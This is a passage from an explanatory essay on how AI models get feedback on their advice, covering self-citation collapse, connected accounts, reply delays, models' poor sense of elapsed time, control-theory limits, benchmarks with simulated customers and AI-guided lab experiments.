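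Druck and Smith also simulated what happens when a model keeps finding its own answers. In the most realistic version, they gave the model real web pages and had it answer a question ten times. The model then expanded one of its answers into an article, which the researchers added to the pool of pages they searched for the next round's material. For questions that compare things, such as which Twitch streamers are best, they counted the answers as collapsed when all ten named exactly the same items. With GPT-5.2 Chat, the answers to 2% of these questions had collapsed at the start and 77% by the end, after up to 30 rounds. Across all versions and models, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%) ended in collapse.

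In a version that replaced one original page per round with a model's article, the first replacement raised the share of collapsed comparison questions from 3% to 22.8%. The models cited their own articles more often than the number of those articles would predict, even after Druck and Smith controlled for quality. The answers could also change over the rounds. In one simulation, the game *Half-Life* appeared in all ten answers about the best video games in the first round, but in none by the tenth.

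Only the model published new pages in these simulations, whereas on the real web its articles would compete with new pages by people and other models. Collapse also measures only how similar the answers are, and identical answers can all be right. Still, the bias toward the model's own text appeared while most of the original pages were still there, so AI text doesn't have to dominate the web before the bias appears.

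Chatbots can also pick up errors from one another. In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia. *When AI cites AI! ChatGPT starts citing Elon Musk’s Grokipedia for answers* (Divya, 2026) reports that the Guardian tested GPT-5.2 in January 2026 and found nine citations of Grokipedia. One involved a claim about the historian Richard Evans that the newspaper had already debunked. Liberal.gr's *Το ChatGPT αντλεί απαντήσεις από την Grokipedia του Ίλον Μασκ* says that the test included more than a dozen questions and that Claude seemed to cite Grokipedia too. ChatGPT didn't cite Grokipedia on subjects where Grokipedia's errors were well known, such as the January 6 attack on the US Capitol, but did on more obscure ones, where a reader is less likely to notice a mistake.

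Adair's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026) also credits Grokipedia with finding facts in obscure parts of the internet. Chatbots still rely on it much less than on Wikipedia. Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports that Ahrefs counted 356,200 AI citations for Grokipedia and 24.9 million for Wikipedia, about 70 times as many.

### Email, calendars and health records

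Connected accounts avoid much of this trouble. An employer's reply or a laboratory result is usually new information from outside the chat, and it doesn't have to be published and found by a crawler before it reaches the account.

A connected account may contain the advice as well as its result. Suppose a chatbot writes a cover letter, the user emails it, and the employer sends a rejection. The letter is in the sent folder and the rejection is in the inbox, often in the same thread. The model can then match the rejection to the letter the user actually sent, including any changes the user made, but it can't see why the employer said no.

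By early 2026 the major chatbots could read many such accounts with the user's permission. ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot could connect to Gmail and Google Calendar. In January OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, which lets users in the United States connect medical records and data from apps such as Apple Health, and Anthropic announced health-record connections for paying American subscribers. That month Google also introduced Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on a user's Gmail, photos, YouTube activity and searches. Purchases can also show up in email, since shops send receipts and refund notices.

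These records are accurate but incomplete. A calendar shows that the user booked a physiotherapist, but not whether they went. A refund shows that the user returned the water filter the chatbot recommended, but not whether it leaked or just didn't fit. Medical records can be more informative. If a user's cholesterol falls after three months on a diet the chatbot suggested, the record may also show that a doctor prescribed a statin in the second month, which the user might not have thought to mention. But most outcomes, including what happened to the renamed photos, aren't recorded in any of these accounts.

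Access alone doesn't produce feedback, because the chatbot still has to search for it. In an ordinary chat, a question about interview clothes might not prompt a search for old job rejections. ChatGPT's scheduled tasks can run without a new question from the user. Pulse, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, goes further. It does research overnight and chooses what to present in the morning, using past chats and, if the user allows it, Gmail and Google Calendar.

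What a scheduled check finds depends on its instructions. A model asked to "tell me about urgent emails" may skip a polite rejection. Asking it to "compare any reply from an employer with the letter I sent" gives it both the rejection and a reason to connect it with the advice, possibly before the applicant has opened the email.

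## How long a result takes to return, and when that is too slow

A pasted error can reach a chatbot within a minute of its advice, while a complaint on a hiking forum may take a month. Delay has five parts: the user reads the advice, acts on it, waits for the world to respond, notices the result and reports it. Writing *t* for the length of each part,

delay = *t*<sub>read</sub> + *t*<sub>act</sub> + *t*<sub>world</sub> + *t*<sub>notice</sub> + *t*<sub>report</sub>

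The table gives rough estimates, not measurements, for four ordinary jobs.

| Part of the delay | Fixing a script | Resealing a shower | Stretching for heel pain | Growing bacteria on a plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1–3 minutes | 1–3 minutes | 1–3 minutes | 1–3 minutes |
| Acting | seconds to minutes | hours to days, with a trip to the shop | minutes a day | an hour or more, once the bench is free |
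| World's response | seconds to minutes | a day to cure, weeks to show a leak | weeks to months | overnight to two days |
| Noticing | seconds for a crash, months for a lost photo | hours to months | days to weeks | minutes to hours |
| Reporting | under a minute if pasted | minutes to days | until the next chat | minutes to days |

To simulate realistic conversations, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) assumed in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* that people read about 238 words a minute and typically type about 37. At those speeds, a 500-word answer takes about two minutes to read, and a 40-word report takes about one minute to type.

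In the script example, the person causes most of the delay. Most of the delay in the heel example is the time the tendon takes to respond, which faster reporting would not shorten. The time it takes to notice a result varies the most, because it depends on whether a failure is visible.

### What timestamped chats show

*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that people had shared publicly from five chatbots. The pages from ChatGPT and Grok include the time of nearly every message. With the longest 1% of intervals removed, users took an average of 1,580 seconds (about 26 minutes) to answer ChatGPT and 931 seconds (about 16 minutes) to answer Grok. ChatGPT took an average of 18 seconds to answer users, and Grok took 25.

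Those averages make users look slower than they usually are, because a few people who come back after dinner or the next day raise the average a great deal. *Raincheck* (2026) found a median of 101 seconds across 102 intervals from ShareChat conversations that contained images or other media. *ServeGen* (2025) reports that on a commercial service running the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the time from one user message to the next clustered around 100 seconds, again with a very long tail. Both figures can include time the model spent writing, so the users themselves may have been a little faster. *Mitigating the Carbon Footprint of Chatbots as Consumers* (2025) found pauses of up to several days within a single conversation.

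Yan and colleagues found that users took longer on average to respond to longer chatbot replies, though the average wait leveled off at around 4,000 to 6,000 characters. But reply length explained almost none of the variation in wait times (the correlation was 0.03 for ChatGPT and 0.02 for Grok). What the user was doing, and whether they were still at the keyboard, probably mattered much more.

In a hundred seconds, a user can read about 400 words, or skim a reply and run a short script, but can't reseal a shower. Most quick follow-ups therefore can't report a slow result, and many don't report a result at all. The logs also contain an interval only when the user wrote again in the same chat. The longer a result takes, the more likely the user is to report it in a new chat or never, so these figures show how soon users continue a conversation and leave out most of the slow results in the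 table.

### What direct actuation removes

Coding agents record each session, so researchers can time people and tools in the same work. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) gathered about 4,300 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers, including themselves, between September 2025 and June 2026. In the table below, a request is everything the agent does between receiving a task and handing control back.

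| What Zhu and colleagues timed | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the person's next message | 1.4 minutes | 20.6 minutes | 13.9 hours |
| One stretch of writing by the model | 5.7 seconds | 22.2 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| One tool call | 0.3 seconds | 13.6 seconds | 3.6 minutes |
| One whole request | 38 seconds | 6.4 minutes | 44 minutes |

The median wait for a person is about 280 times as long as the median tool call. That overstates how much faster the agent's loop runs, because the model also has to write each command, which takes longer than running it. A typical cycle of writing and running takes about six seconds. If a person had to relay the result, it would take about a minute and a half, or 15 times as long. (This adds medians, which is only approximately right.)

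Waiting for people took up 92% of all session time. Much of this came from sessions that developers left open overnight or for days, and if each wait counts for an hour at most, the share falls to 64%. These developers had an agent to run the code for them, so they spent the waits reading its work, thinking about what to ask for next, or doing something else, which makes the waits an imprecise measure of how long a person takes to relay a result.

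An agent that acts directly can shorten every part of the delay except the world's response, though to notice the result sooner it has to run the right check. Only about 4% of the tool calls in TraceLab lasted longer than a minute, but they made up 85% of the time spent on tools. *Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (2026) describes a typical case, in which an agent has started to build a software library and the compiler is on the fortieth of 66 files. The agent has to wait just as a person would. The paper argues that no estimate made before such a call can predict how long it will take, although the running program often contains that information. Outside computing, the world's response usually takes longer. A robot could scrape out the old sealant in the shower and apply the new, but the sealant would still need a day to cure.

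Some tool calls also have to wait for a person. One of Claude Code's tools asks the user a question and can take minutes to return. In Codex, results usually took a fraction of a second longer to come back than the commands took to run, but for the slowest 1% of calls the difference was ten seconds or more. Zhu and colleagues suspect that some of these commands were waiting for approval.

The longest agent turns are also getting longer. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code, including tool calls, lasted about 45 seconds and had hardly changed for months, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. If the agent misunderstands the task at the start of such a turn, the user may not correct it for 45 minutes. The user can interrupt sooner, because a message sent while the agent is working reaches the model with the next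 tool result, but will only do so if they are watching.

### The gap the model cannot perceive

A language model doesn't run between calls, so it can't measure how long a wait has lasted. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) calls this idle period the standby state. When the next message arrives, the model can determine how long the text is but not how long the user took over it. The user may have thought for an hour before writing ten words, or pasted a thousand in two seconds.

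The paper's title asks whether language models know that time passes, and its answer is a qualified yes for the time a model spends writing. Wang and colleagues showed six models pairs of conversations and asked which reply had taken longer to generate. With no hints, the models chose correctly between 67% and 92% of the time, mostly by picking the longer reply. When the researchers added false timestamps that gave the longer reply the shorter time, the two smallest models followed the timestamps in only 27% and 48% of cases, while two models trained to reason at length followed them in at least 98%. A good model can estimate time from the amount of text, and will use timestamps instead if it has them. Neither ability helps when two weeks pass with no text and no timestamp.

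Even if the software adds timestamps, the model still has to act on them. Cheng and colleagues tested this with a dataset called TicToc. In each conversation, an assistant looks something up, and later the user asks a question that depends on the result. The assistant can either reuse that result or look it up again. The 76 scenarios range from astronomical data, which hardly changes, to stock prices, which change within seconds. Each conversation has three versions, with different gaps before the last question. The gaps average three seconds, three minutes and three hours for stock prices, and three minutes, three days and three months for the scenarios with the slowest-changing data.

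At least five people judged each version, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear verdict. They scored each of 18 models by averaging how often it looked again when people thought it should and how often it refrained when people thought it didn't need to, so a model that always does the same thing scores 50%. The best model scored just over 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with them.

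When given timestamps, most models looked things up more often, even when the old answer was still good. They also looked things up more in longer conversations with similar elapsed time, so they may have been using the number of messages to estimate time. Stating the gap directly ("2 minutes passed") added at most a few percentage points. In the Qwen3 models, whose written reasoning the researchers could read, fewer than 4% of the reasoning traces contained a timestamp, although other tests have shown that the models could do the arithmetic.

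When a user returns to a chat in which they wrote "the website is down", an advice-only chatbot has to decide whether to continue troubleshooting or ask if the site is still down. Continuing makes sense after two minutes, but after two days it makes more sense to ask.

TicToc's models date from 2025 or earlier. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, which powered ChatGPT at the time. Two copies of the model had four, five or six minutes to negotiate a job offer. The software counted speaking time at 150 words a minute, and the models were given this rule, so they could in principle have tracked the time by counting words. They reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when told only the total time at the start, and in 32% when each message also gave the time left. When the limit was a number of messages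 instead, they reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations.

The model could negotiate, and could pace itself by something it could count in its context. The improvement from 4% to 32% doesn't prove that it had failed to track time, because the countdown may have helped just by making the deadline more urgent. In follow-up tests in May 2026, verbal cues of urgency sometimes worked better than numbers. Telling the models to estimate the remaining time themselves helped some and hurt others.

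Training helps more than instructions do. Cheng and colleagues trained five small models on some of TicToc's scenarios and found very large gains on the others, whereas a general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. A prompt with worked examples did help OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with three billion parameters to decide such things as whether a stored result had expired or a background job had finished. With the elapsed time written in its prompt, the model was 98.9% accurate. *ChronoState* notes that ordinary code is even more reliable for simple checks like these. In another version, which supplied the time through a separate channel outside the text, accuracy was 93%. When the researchers shuffled the times between examples, the model still relied on them, and its accuracy fell to 33%, compared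 with 55% when it was given no time at all.

ChatGPT and Grok already store a time for nearly every message, but the model can use those times only if the software puts them into its context. If the model is given only the current date, it can work out the age of a dated log but not how long ago it gave its advice. Users can supply the timing themselves by writing "I did this on Sunday and it's now Thursday."

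### How much feedback an unstable process needs

How much a delay matters depends on whether the problem gets worse during it. A script that crashed on Sunday is in the same state on Thursday, so a late report only delays the fix. But algae in a swimming pool multiply, and a broomstick balanced on a palm tips faster the further it leans. Engineers call processes that get worse by themselves unstable. The data-rate theorem in control theory gives the exact minimum feedback needed to keep such a process under control. Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, and Girish Nair and Robin Evans, proved several versions of it in the early 2000s.

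In the simplest case, one number describes how far the process is from where it should be:

*x*<sub>*k*+1</sub> = λ*x*<sub>*k*</sub> + *u*<sub>*k*</sub> + *d*<sub>*k*</sub>

Here *k* counts the reports, *x*<sub>*k*</sub> is the error at the time of report *k*, and λ is the factor by which an error grows from one report to the next if it is not corrected. The controller's correction is *u*<sub>*k*</sub>, and *d*<sub>*k*</sub> is the effect of outside disturbances, such as gusts of wind.

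Suppose the error could be anywhere in a range of width *L*. A report of *R* bits can distinguish 2<sup>*R*</sup> possibilities, so it can narrow the range to *L*/2<sup>*R*</sup>. By the next report, the process has stretched that range by a factor of |λ|, the absolute value of λ. The controller's correction can shift the range but can't narrow it. The new width is |λ|*L*/2<sup>*R*</sup>, which is smaller than *L* only if 2<sup>*R*</sup> > |λ|, that is, if *R* > log<sub>2</sub>|λ|.

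A process with several numbers has several modes, which are patterns of error that each grow or shrink at their own rate. Mode *i* has its own factor λ<sub>*i*</sub>. (Mathematically, these are the eigenvalues of the matrix that takes the process from one step to the next.) The theorem requires

*R* > Σ log<sub>2</sub>|λ<sub>*i*</sub>|, summed over the modes with |λ<sub>*i*</sub>| > 1

Modes with |λ<sub>*i*</sub>| below 1 die out by themselves and need no bits. If *R* is above the sum and the disturbances are bounded, some method of reporting and correcting can keep the error within bounds, but no method can if *R* is below the sum.

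Suppose a user replies every five minutes and the process has one unstable mode. If errors double every *T* minutes, they grow by a factor of λ = 2<sup>5/*T*</sup> between replies, and each reply must contain more than 5/*T* bits about the process.

| Errors double every | Bits needed per reply | Growth of an error between replies | Share of replies that can go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| day | 0.0035 | 1.002 times | 99.5% |
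| hour | 0.083 | 1.06 times | 89% |
| 5 minutes | 1 | 2 times | 25% |
| minute | 5 | 32 times | 0.1% |
| second | 300 | 2<sup>300</sup> times | practically none |

The last column comes from a related result. When reports are exact but some get lost at random, the average squared error stays bounded only if the share lost is below 1/λ<sup>2</sup>.

If errors double daily and the user sends 288 replies a day, the borderline rate is 1/288 of a bit per reply, which is one yes-or-no answer a day, and two a day would be plenty.

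If errors double every second, each reply needs more than 300 bits. A 90-digit number holds about that much, so the reply could be short, but nobody can measure a pool or a broomstick to 90 digits. Disturbances are a worse problem. If they can add a range of width *D* between one report and the next, the uncertainty just before each report settles at *D*/(1 − |λ|/2<sup>*R*</sup>), which is never less than *D*, however long the reports are. A disturbance just after a reply also grows by a factor of 2<sup>300</sup>, about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, before the next reply. At that rate, an error the width of an atom would grow wider than the observable universe in just over two minutes. A real broomstick would hit the floor long before then, and the error would stop growing.

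Whether a reply is slow or fast therefore depends on the process it is meant to steer. An error that doubles daily grows by about half in 13.9 hours, the threshold for the slowest 1% of waits in TraceLab. An error that doubles every minute grows 2.6-fold during the median wait of 1.4 minutes, and more than a million-fold during a wait at the 90th percentile. Agents can also be too slow. An error that doubles every second grows about 50-fold in the 5.7 seconds a model takes to write its next command, so a language model that had to choose each movement would drop the broomstick too. It would do better to write a small program that does the balancing.

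A chatbot violates several of the theorem's assumptions, mostly to its disadvantage. The theorem assumes that the controller knows λ and knows exactly what its corrections do. A chatbot that advises on a green pool doesn't know how fast that pool turns green, and the user may add only half the chlorine it recommends. The theorem also assumes that errors grow by a constant factor, which is usually true of real processes only while the errors are small.

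It also assumes correct reports on a fixed schedule, whereas users write when it suits them, get things wrong and often don't report at all. In an unstable process, the error caused by a wrong report keeps growing until a later report exposes it. Many messages also contain no information about the process. For example, "Thanks, and how do I clean the filter?" is a few hundred bits of text but gives no information about the algae.

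The controller also needs the elapsed time, because the growth factor depends on it. If the pool's algae double daily, they barely change during a five-minute gap between messages but multiply 32 times over during a five-day gap. A model without timestamps may be unable to distinguish the two gaps, and would then recommend the same dose after both.

The theorem assumes that every correction comes from the controller at the far end of the channel, but the user is at the pool and can act without asking the chatbot. If the chatbot's advice is a rule, such as adding a chlorine tablet whenever the test strip reads below 1, the user can make the frequent corrections alone and needs the chat only for occasional changes to the rule.

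## The same work with a person in the loop and without one

The most direct way to find out what a person in the loop adds or takes away is to give a model the same job twice, once with full control and once with another person controlling part of it. Researchers at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, came close to this in 2025 with a test about faulty phones.

### Fixing a phone that someone else is holding

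Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, had models act as support agents for a phone company. In each task, a customer has a problem such as mobile data that doesn't work. The agent has 13 tools for reading and changing the company's records, for example to enable roaming on the customer's line. The customer's simulated phone has another 30 tools, half for checking its state and half for changing it. Only the customer, played by a second model (GPT-4.1), can use these. To get airplane mode turned off, the agent has to ask the customer to do it and then rely on the customer's account of what happened.

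The researchers built the tasks from small faults, each with a known fix and an automatic check. They combined the faults into 2,285 tasks and took a balanced sample of 114, with two to nine faults each. A task counts as solved only if the phone passes the checks at the end, however friendly or plausible the conversation was. Each model tried every task four times.

In the normal condition, the model guides the customer. In the no-user condition, the model gets a written ticket and controls the phone as well as the records. In a third condition, the model receives the full list of actions that solve the problem, but still has to get the customer to carry out the ones on the phone.

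GPT-4.1 solved about 52% of the tasks when it controlled everything and 34% when it had to guide the customer, a drop of 18 percentage points. OpenAI's o4-mini dropped 25 points, from about 67% to 42%. Each model therefore solved over a third fewer tasks when guiding a customer. Giving the models the solution raised both scores, o4-mini's by more, so working out what to do was also part of the difficulty.

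The drops of 18 and 25 points probably overstate how much a model's performance suffers when it acts through someone else, because the conditions also differed in what the model was told. A model working alone got a ticket that summarized the problem and stated the criteria for success. A model with a customer had to ask what was wrong, which is a fair part of the comparison because an adviser always has to do that. But it also wasn't given the criteria for success, which the researchers could have provided without removing the customer.

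The simulated customer also made mistakes. Two annotators reviewed each of 50 telecom conversations and found customer errors in 8 (16%). In 3 (6%), the error made the task impossible, for instance because the customer's request contradicted their own goal. If that rate holds across the test, such errors explain at most about 6 of GPT-4.1's 18 points, though in a sample of 50 the true rate could easily be twice as high. Simulated customers in Sierra's retail and airline tests, who had no tools, made errors in 40% and 47% of conversations. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate in telecom to the phone, which limits what the customer can do and see.

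Long tasks were much harder than short ones. With a customer, both models solved almost none of the tasks that needed more than seven actions. Without one they did better, by 30 to 40 points on short tasks but under 20 on long ones. The customer mattered at least as much in the long tasks, because a model that solves 15% alone and almost nothing with a customer has lost nearly all its successes, even though the gap is only 15 points. Both models also failed most of the long tasks without a customer, so the customer was not the only reason these tasks were hard.

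### What remains of the gap in 2026

Newer models have almost no trouble guiding this customer. The best score on the live leaderboard Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* is 99.1%, or 113 of the 114 tasks. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. Neither leaderboard covers the no-user condition, so they don't measure the gap directly. But a model that already solves 99% of the tasks could gain only about one point by taking over the phone, so the gap on this test has practically closed for the best models. The conference summary of *τ²-Bench* still gives 34–49% for "the best current assistants", which was true of models from early 2025.

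Part of the rise may come from changes to the test. For *τ³-Bench*, an expanded version, Sierra corrected telecom, retail and airline tasks that had wrong expected actions or ambiguous instructions, so scores from before and after aren't strictly comparable. The test has also become too easy to separate strong models from weak ones. Two of the top three on Artificial Analysis' list are small, fast models. Sierra now points to harder banking tasks, in which the agent has to find the right rules in a large set of company documents. The best model, GPT-5.5, solves 37.4% of them.

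Scores also depend on which model plays the customer. Wizwand's *Agentic Task on tau2 Telecom* lists two results from January 2026 for HyperCLOVA X 32B Think, a Korean model. It scored 92.3% when GPT-5.1 played the customer and 65.1% when GPT-4.1 did. That 27-point difference is larger than either drop that Barres and colleagues found when they added a customer. GPT-5.1 as the agent scored about 81% with both customers. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but some agents may depend more than others on a competent customer.

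The channel between the person and the model also affects performance. Sierra tested voice agents on simulated support calls, both with clean audio and under realistic conditions, where the caller had an accent, a noisy café in the background and a bad line. Text models that don't reason before answering solve about 54% of such tasks. Voice agents solved 31% to 51% with clean audio and 26% to 38% under realistic conditions. In a common failure, the agent misheard one letter of a name or confirmation code that the caller had given correctly, so it couldn't verify the caller's identity or continue with the task.

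### Real customers

Simulated customers cost a few cents per task, but they aren't much like people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer in Sierra's original test with 451 real participants. They kept the agent and the 165 airline and retail tasks the same, and compared the participants with 31 models playing the same role. On a 0-to-100 scale of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7.

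The simulators were too cooperative. They gave complete information early and rarely seemed unsure. When the agent made a mistake, the simulators quietly tried another approach, whereas real people were more likely to object. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" that raises agents' success rates above what they achieve with people. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing a user, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

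*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found a less consistent bias. The researchers chose 18 retail tasks on which a GPT-4o agent had succeeded 50% of the time on average with a simulated customer. The same agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with participants in the United States, so the simulated average was only about five points too high. The simulated results were further off for individual groups of tasks. With people, the agent succeeded only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated attempts, and 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five. Some of this is probably chance, because tasks picked for five failures in a row will include a few where the agent was just unlucky.

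In the retail and airline tasks, the customer only provides information, and the agent makes all the changes. In the telecom tasks, the customer also has to operate a phone. A real person might open the wrong menu, misread the status bar or report that they restarted the phone when they only locked the screen. The customers behind the 99% scores can't make most of these mistakes, because software carries out their actions and tells them exactly what happened. The scores therefore show that current models can direct a customer who acts and reports reliably. They don't show how much of the gap would return if customers made these mistakes.

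### Two laboratory loops

Two OpenAI projects used GPT-5 in longer loops with real experiments. People carried out the model's proposals in the first project, and robots did most of the work in the second.

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes work with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. GPT-5 proposed changes to a routine procedure for copying DNA. In each round, it suggested eight to ten variants. Scientists tested them and uploaded the results, which were included in the next prompt. Apart from answering clarifying questions, the scientists gave the model no guidance. They moved variants that needed materials the laboratory didn't have to a later round. After five rounds, 44 reactions and a separate search for improvements to another step, the final procedure gave 79 times as many correct copies as the standard one.

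The second project, described in OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. The model designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. Software rejected any design that the robots couldn't carry out, the robots ran the rest, and the data went back to the model. Six rounds produced a recipe that cost 40% less than the best previous one.

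| | Red Queen Bio | Ginkgo |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the experiments | Scientists | Robots, with people handling materials and improving protocols |
| Rounds | 5 | 6 |
| Reactions | 44 | over 36,000 |
| Reactions per round | about 9 | about 6,000 |
| Time | 1–2 days for one experimental cycle | about 3 weeks per round, over three rounds |

Automation multiplied the number of experiments per round by nearly 700, but GPT-5 had only one more round in which to use the results. The robotic rounds weren't faster either. Once GPT-5 had the right tools, it needed three rounds and two months to beat the previous record, or about three weeks per round. The two times in the table aren't quite comparable, because the one to two days cover only an experiment, while the two months also include everything between experiments. But the protein reactions give results on the same day, so the chemistry can't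 account for most of the three weeks. Preparing and running thousands of reactions takes time even with robots, and OpenAI notes that people still had to handle the materials.

The outcomes can't show which loop worked better, because a 79-fold gain and a 40% saving measure different things, on different procedures with different room for improvement. The tools also changed partway through the Ginkgo project, when OpenAI gave GPT-5 a computer for analyzing data, a web browser and relevant papers. Many of its next proposals beat the previous best for reactions on that scale, and those gains came from better information as much as from the robots.

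Most of the 79-fold gain came from a step in which GPT-5 never received a result. The model proposed 13 variants of that step all at once, the scientists tested them, and the best was 36 times as efficient as the standard method. The five rounds of feedback concerned another step and made it 2.6 times as efficient. Someone still had to test the 13 variants to find out which worked, but a person can do that without going back to the chatbot.

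The loop might have achieved more with different instructions. OpenAI used the same prompt throughout, which kept GPT-5 looking for new ideas instead of refining the good ones. The best variant came from the fifth and last round, so there were no further rounds to improve its timing and quantities.

### Improvements that shrank on retesting

The Red Queen Bio project also shows how results can lose accuracy even when trained scientists report them. In the screening rounds, the scientists measured each variant once and passed only the best results on to the next round. When they later retested the top eight variants more thoroughly, many showed smaller effects.

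Picking the best of several single measurements makes some shrinkage likely. Suppose nine variants are all exactly as good as the standard procedure, but chance makes each measurement vary around the true value with a standard deviation of about 30%. On average, the best of the nine will look about 45% better than the standard. If someone reports only that result to the model, the model receives a real, correctly copied measurement that is misleading. Its next proposals may all build on a change that does nothing.

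OpenAI describes a "jackpot" pattern of this kind, in which one family of variants gave very uneven results and a single lucky measurement could carry the whole family into the next round. Leaving out the poor results made this harder to detect, because a model given all the measurements could have identified that close relatives of the winner had failed. Here a problem of coverage (the missing results) and a problem of fidelity (the lucky ones) made each other worse.

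Larger batches alone don't solve this. With 6,000 useless variants and the same amount of noise, the best would look more than twice as good as the standard. Repeating measurements helps, as does looking for patterns across many related experiments, since chance is unlikely to improve all their results at once. A robotic laboratory makes both much cheaper. A chatbot user can repeat measurements on a small scale by trying a fix twice and reporting both attempts, even if one failed.

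The first project also included a small comparison in which human researchers and a robot, built by the company Robot on Rails with Red Queen Bio, each ran the standard procedure and the best variant from the first round. The variant beat the standard procedure 2.39-fold when people did the work and 2.13-fold when the robot did. But the robot's plates had only about a tenth as many colonies (the spots of bacteria that the scientists counted to measure success) as the researchers' plates.

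The robot's results were therefore nearly right about which procedure was better, but badly wrong about how well either worked. The comparison was still useful because whatever the robot did poorly affected both procedures about equally. If the robot had run only the new variant, and the model had compared the count with one from a human-run experiment, a real improvement would have looked like a failure. The same applies to a user's report. A chatbot can learn little about a recipe from "The new recipe made dry bread" if the user's oven dries out every loaf. The oven matters much less if the user reports that "it was drier than my usual loaf, baked the same afternoon."

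### How much depends on the person

Both laboratories had skilled staff. The robot followed the same procedure as the researchers but got low counts, which suggests that skill matters a lot. OpenAI lists "the nuances of manual cell handling" among the things the robot would have to learn. Written instructions leave out much of what an experienced person does without thinking.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks, though the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Because all the participants were novices, the trial also didn't directly measure how much skill matters. Together with the OpenAI projects, the result suggests that good advice helps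 much less when the person receiving it can't carry it out or can't tell what went wrong. In the medical trial, models similarly did far better alone than when members of the public used them.

Sierra's phone test described some simulated customers as a patient 41-year-old office administrator who was used to smartphones, and others as an anxious 64-year-old retired librarian who only shared information when asked. A third group had no description. Models tended to do better with the administrator. Customers with no description were about as hard to help as the librarian, or harder, so leaving out the description doesn't produce an average customer. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't properly model the difference in knowledge between an expert and a novice.

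Results can vary with people's dialect as well as their skill. In the retail tasks, Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after they accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over it reached 19 percentage points, though one of the two groups had only 22 participants. Everyone had the same kinds of task and used the same agent, which could directly control the shop's database. An AI system that carries out the actions itself can still do worse for some people than for others, because it depends on what they tell it.

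### What people contribute besides labor

The person in the loop can cause delay and error, but also knows things that the model can't look up. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) compared agents that worked alone with agents that could message a human partner while both edited the same document. The tasks were planning a trip, analyzing a table of data and writing the literature review for a research paper.

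Teams with simulated partners finished less often than agents working alone. In travel planning, GPT-4o delivered a plan within the step limit 87.3% of the time alone and 74.5% with a partner, because poor communication used up steps. But the work they did finish tended to be better. With real people as partners and judges, the best collaborative agents beat the agents that worked alone in 86% of comparisons for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for literature reviews.

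Preferences probably explain much of the result for travel. An agent can search for flights and hotels without help, but it can't learn by searching that a traveler hates early departures. The phone tasks had a fixed goal and no preferences to discover, so the customer could only help the model reach the goal or get in the way. The human-mediated loop therefore looks worst in tests where software can check the goal, which are also the easiest to build. The collaboration was still clumsy, with communication failures in 65% of the sessions with real people. The models date from 2024, and newer ones should communicate better and do more without help.

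### Thirteen rounds or one prompt

Anthropic's June 2026 report found that the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Claude's chat product and Cowork (an agent for office work) combined. In Claude Code, the median session that produced one contained a single human prompt, though the requests and the tasks behind them were similar.

Several things besides the tools differed, so the comparison doesn't show that direct actuation replaces twelve rounds of human feedback. Users weren't randomly assigned to products. People who write blog posts in a programming agent are probably unusual, and many may have started with notes, earlier posts and a style guide in the folder. Someone who opens a chat may have only a vague idea and use the conversation to develop it. Including Cowork in the first figure also blurs the contrast, because Cowork can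 act through tools too.

The mix of models also differed. Opus, the most capable model family in the comparison, served 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Anthropic could partly check whether this mattered by comparing how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Across all kinds of output, the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. Among conversations that used Sonnet, the middle-sized model, it was still 0.26 points higher, so the choice of model can't explain the whole difference. About two thirds of the 0.37 points came from people handing over more of the work within the same kind of task, and the rest came from a different mix of tasks. These figures cover all outputs, though, and Anthropic didn't publish a similar breakdown for the 13 rounds and the one prompt.

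Blog posts are also a poor example of feedback from the world, because they produce no error messages for Claude Code to read. Claude Code can check that the file exists and the links work, but no command can tell it whether the opening is dull. If users send fewer comments on their posts in Claude Code, tool results haven't replaced those comments. Either the users are content with less control, or they put more into the first prompt, or they edit the draft themselves without telling Claude.

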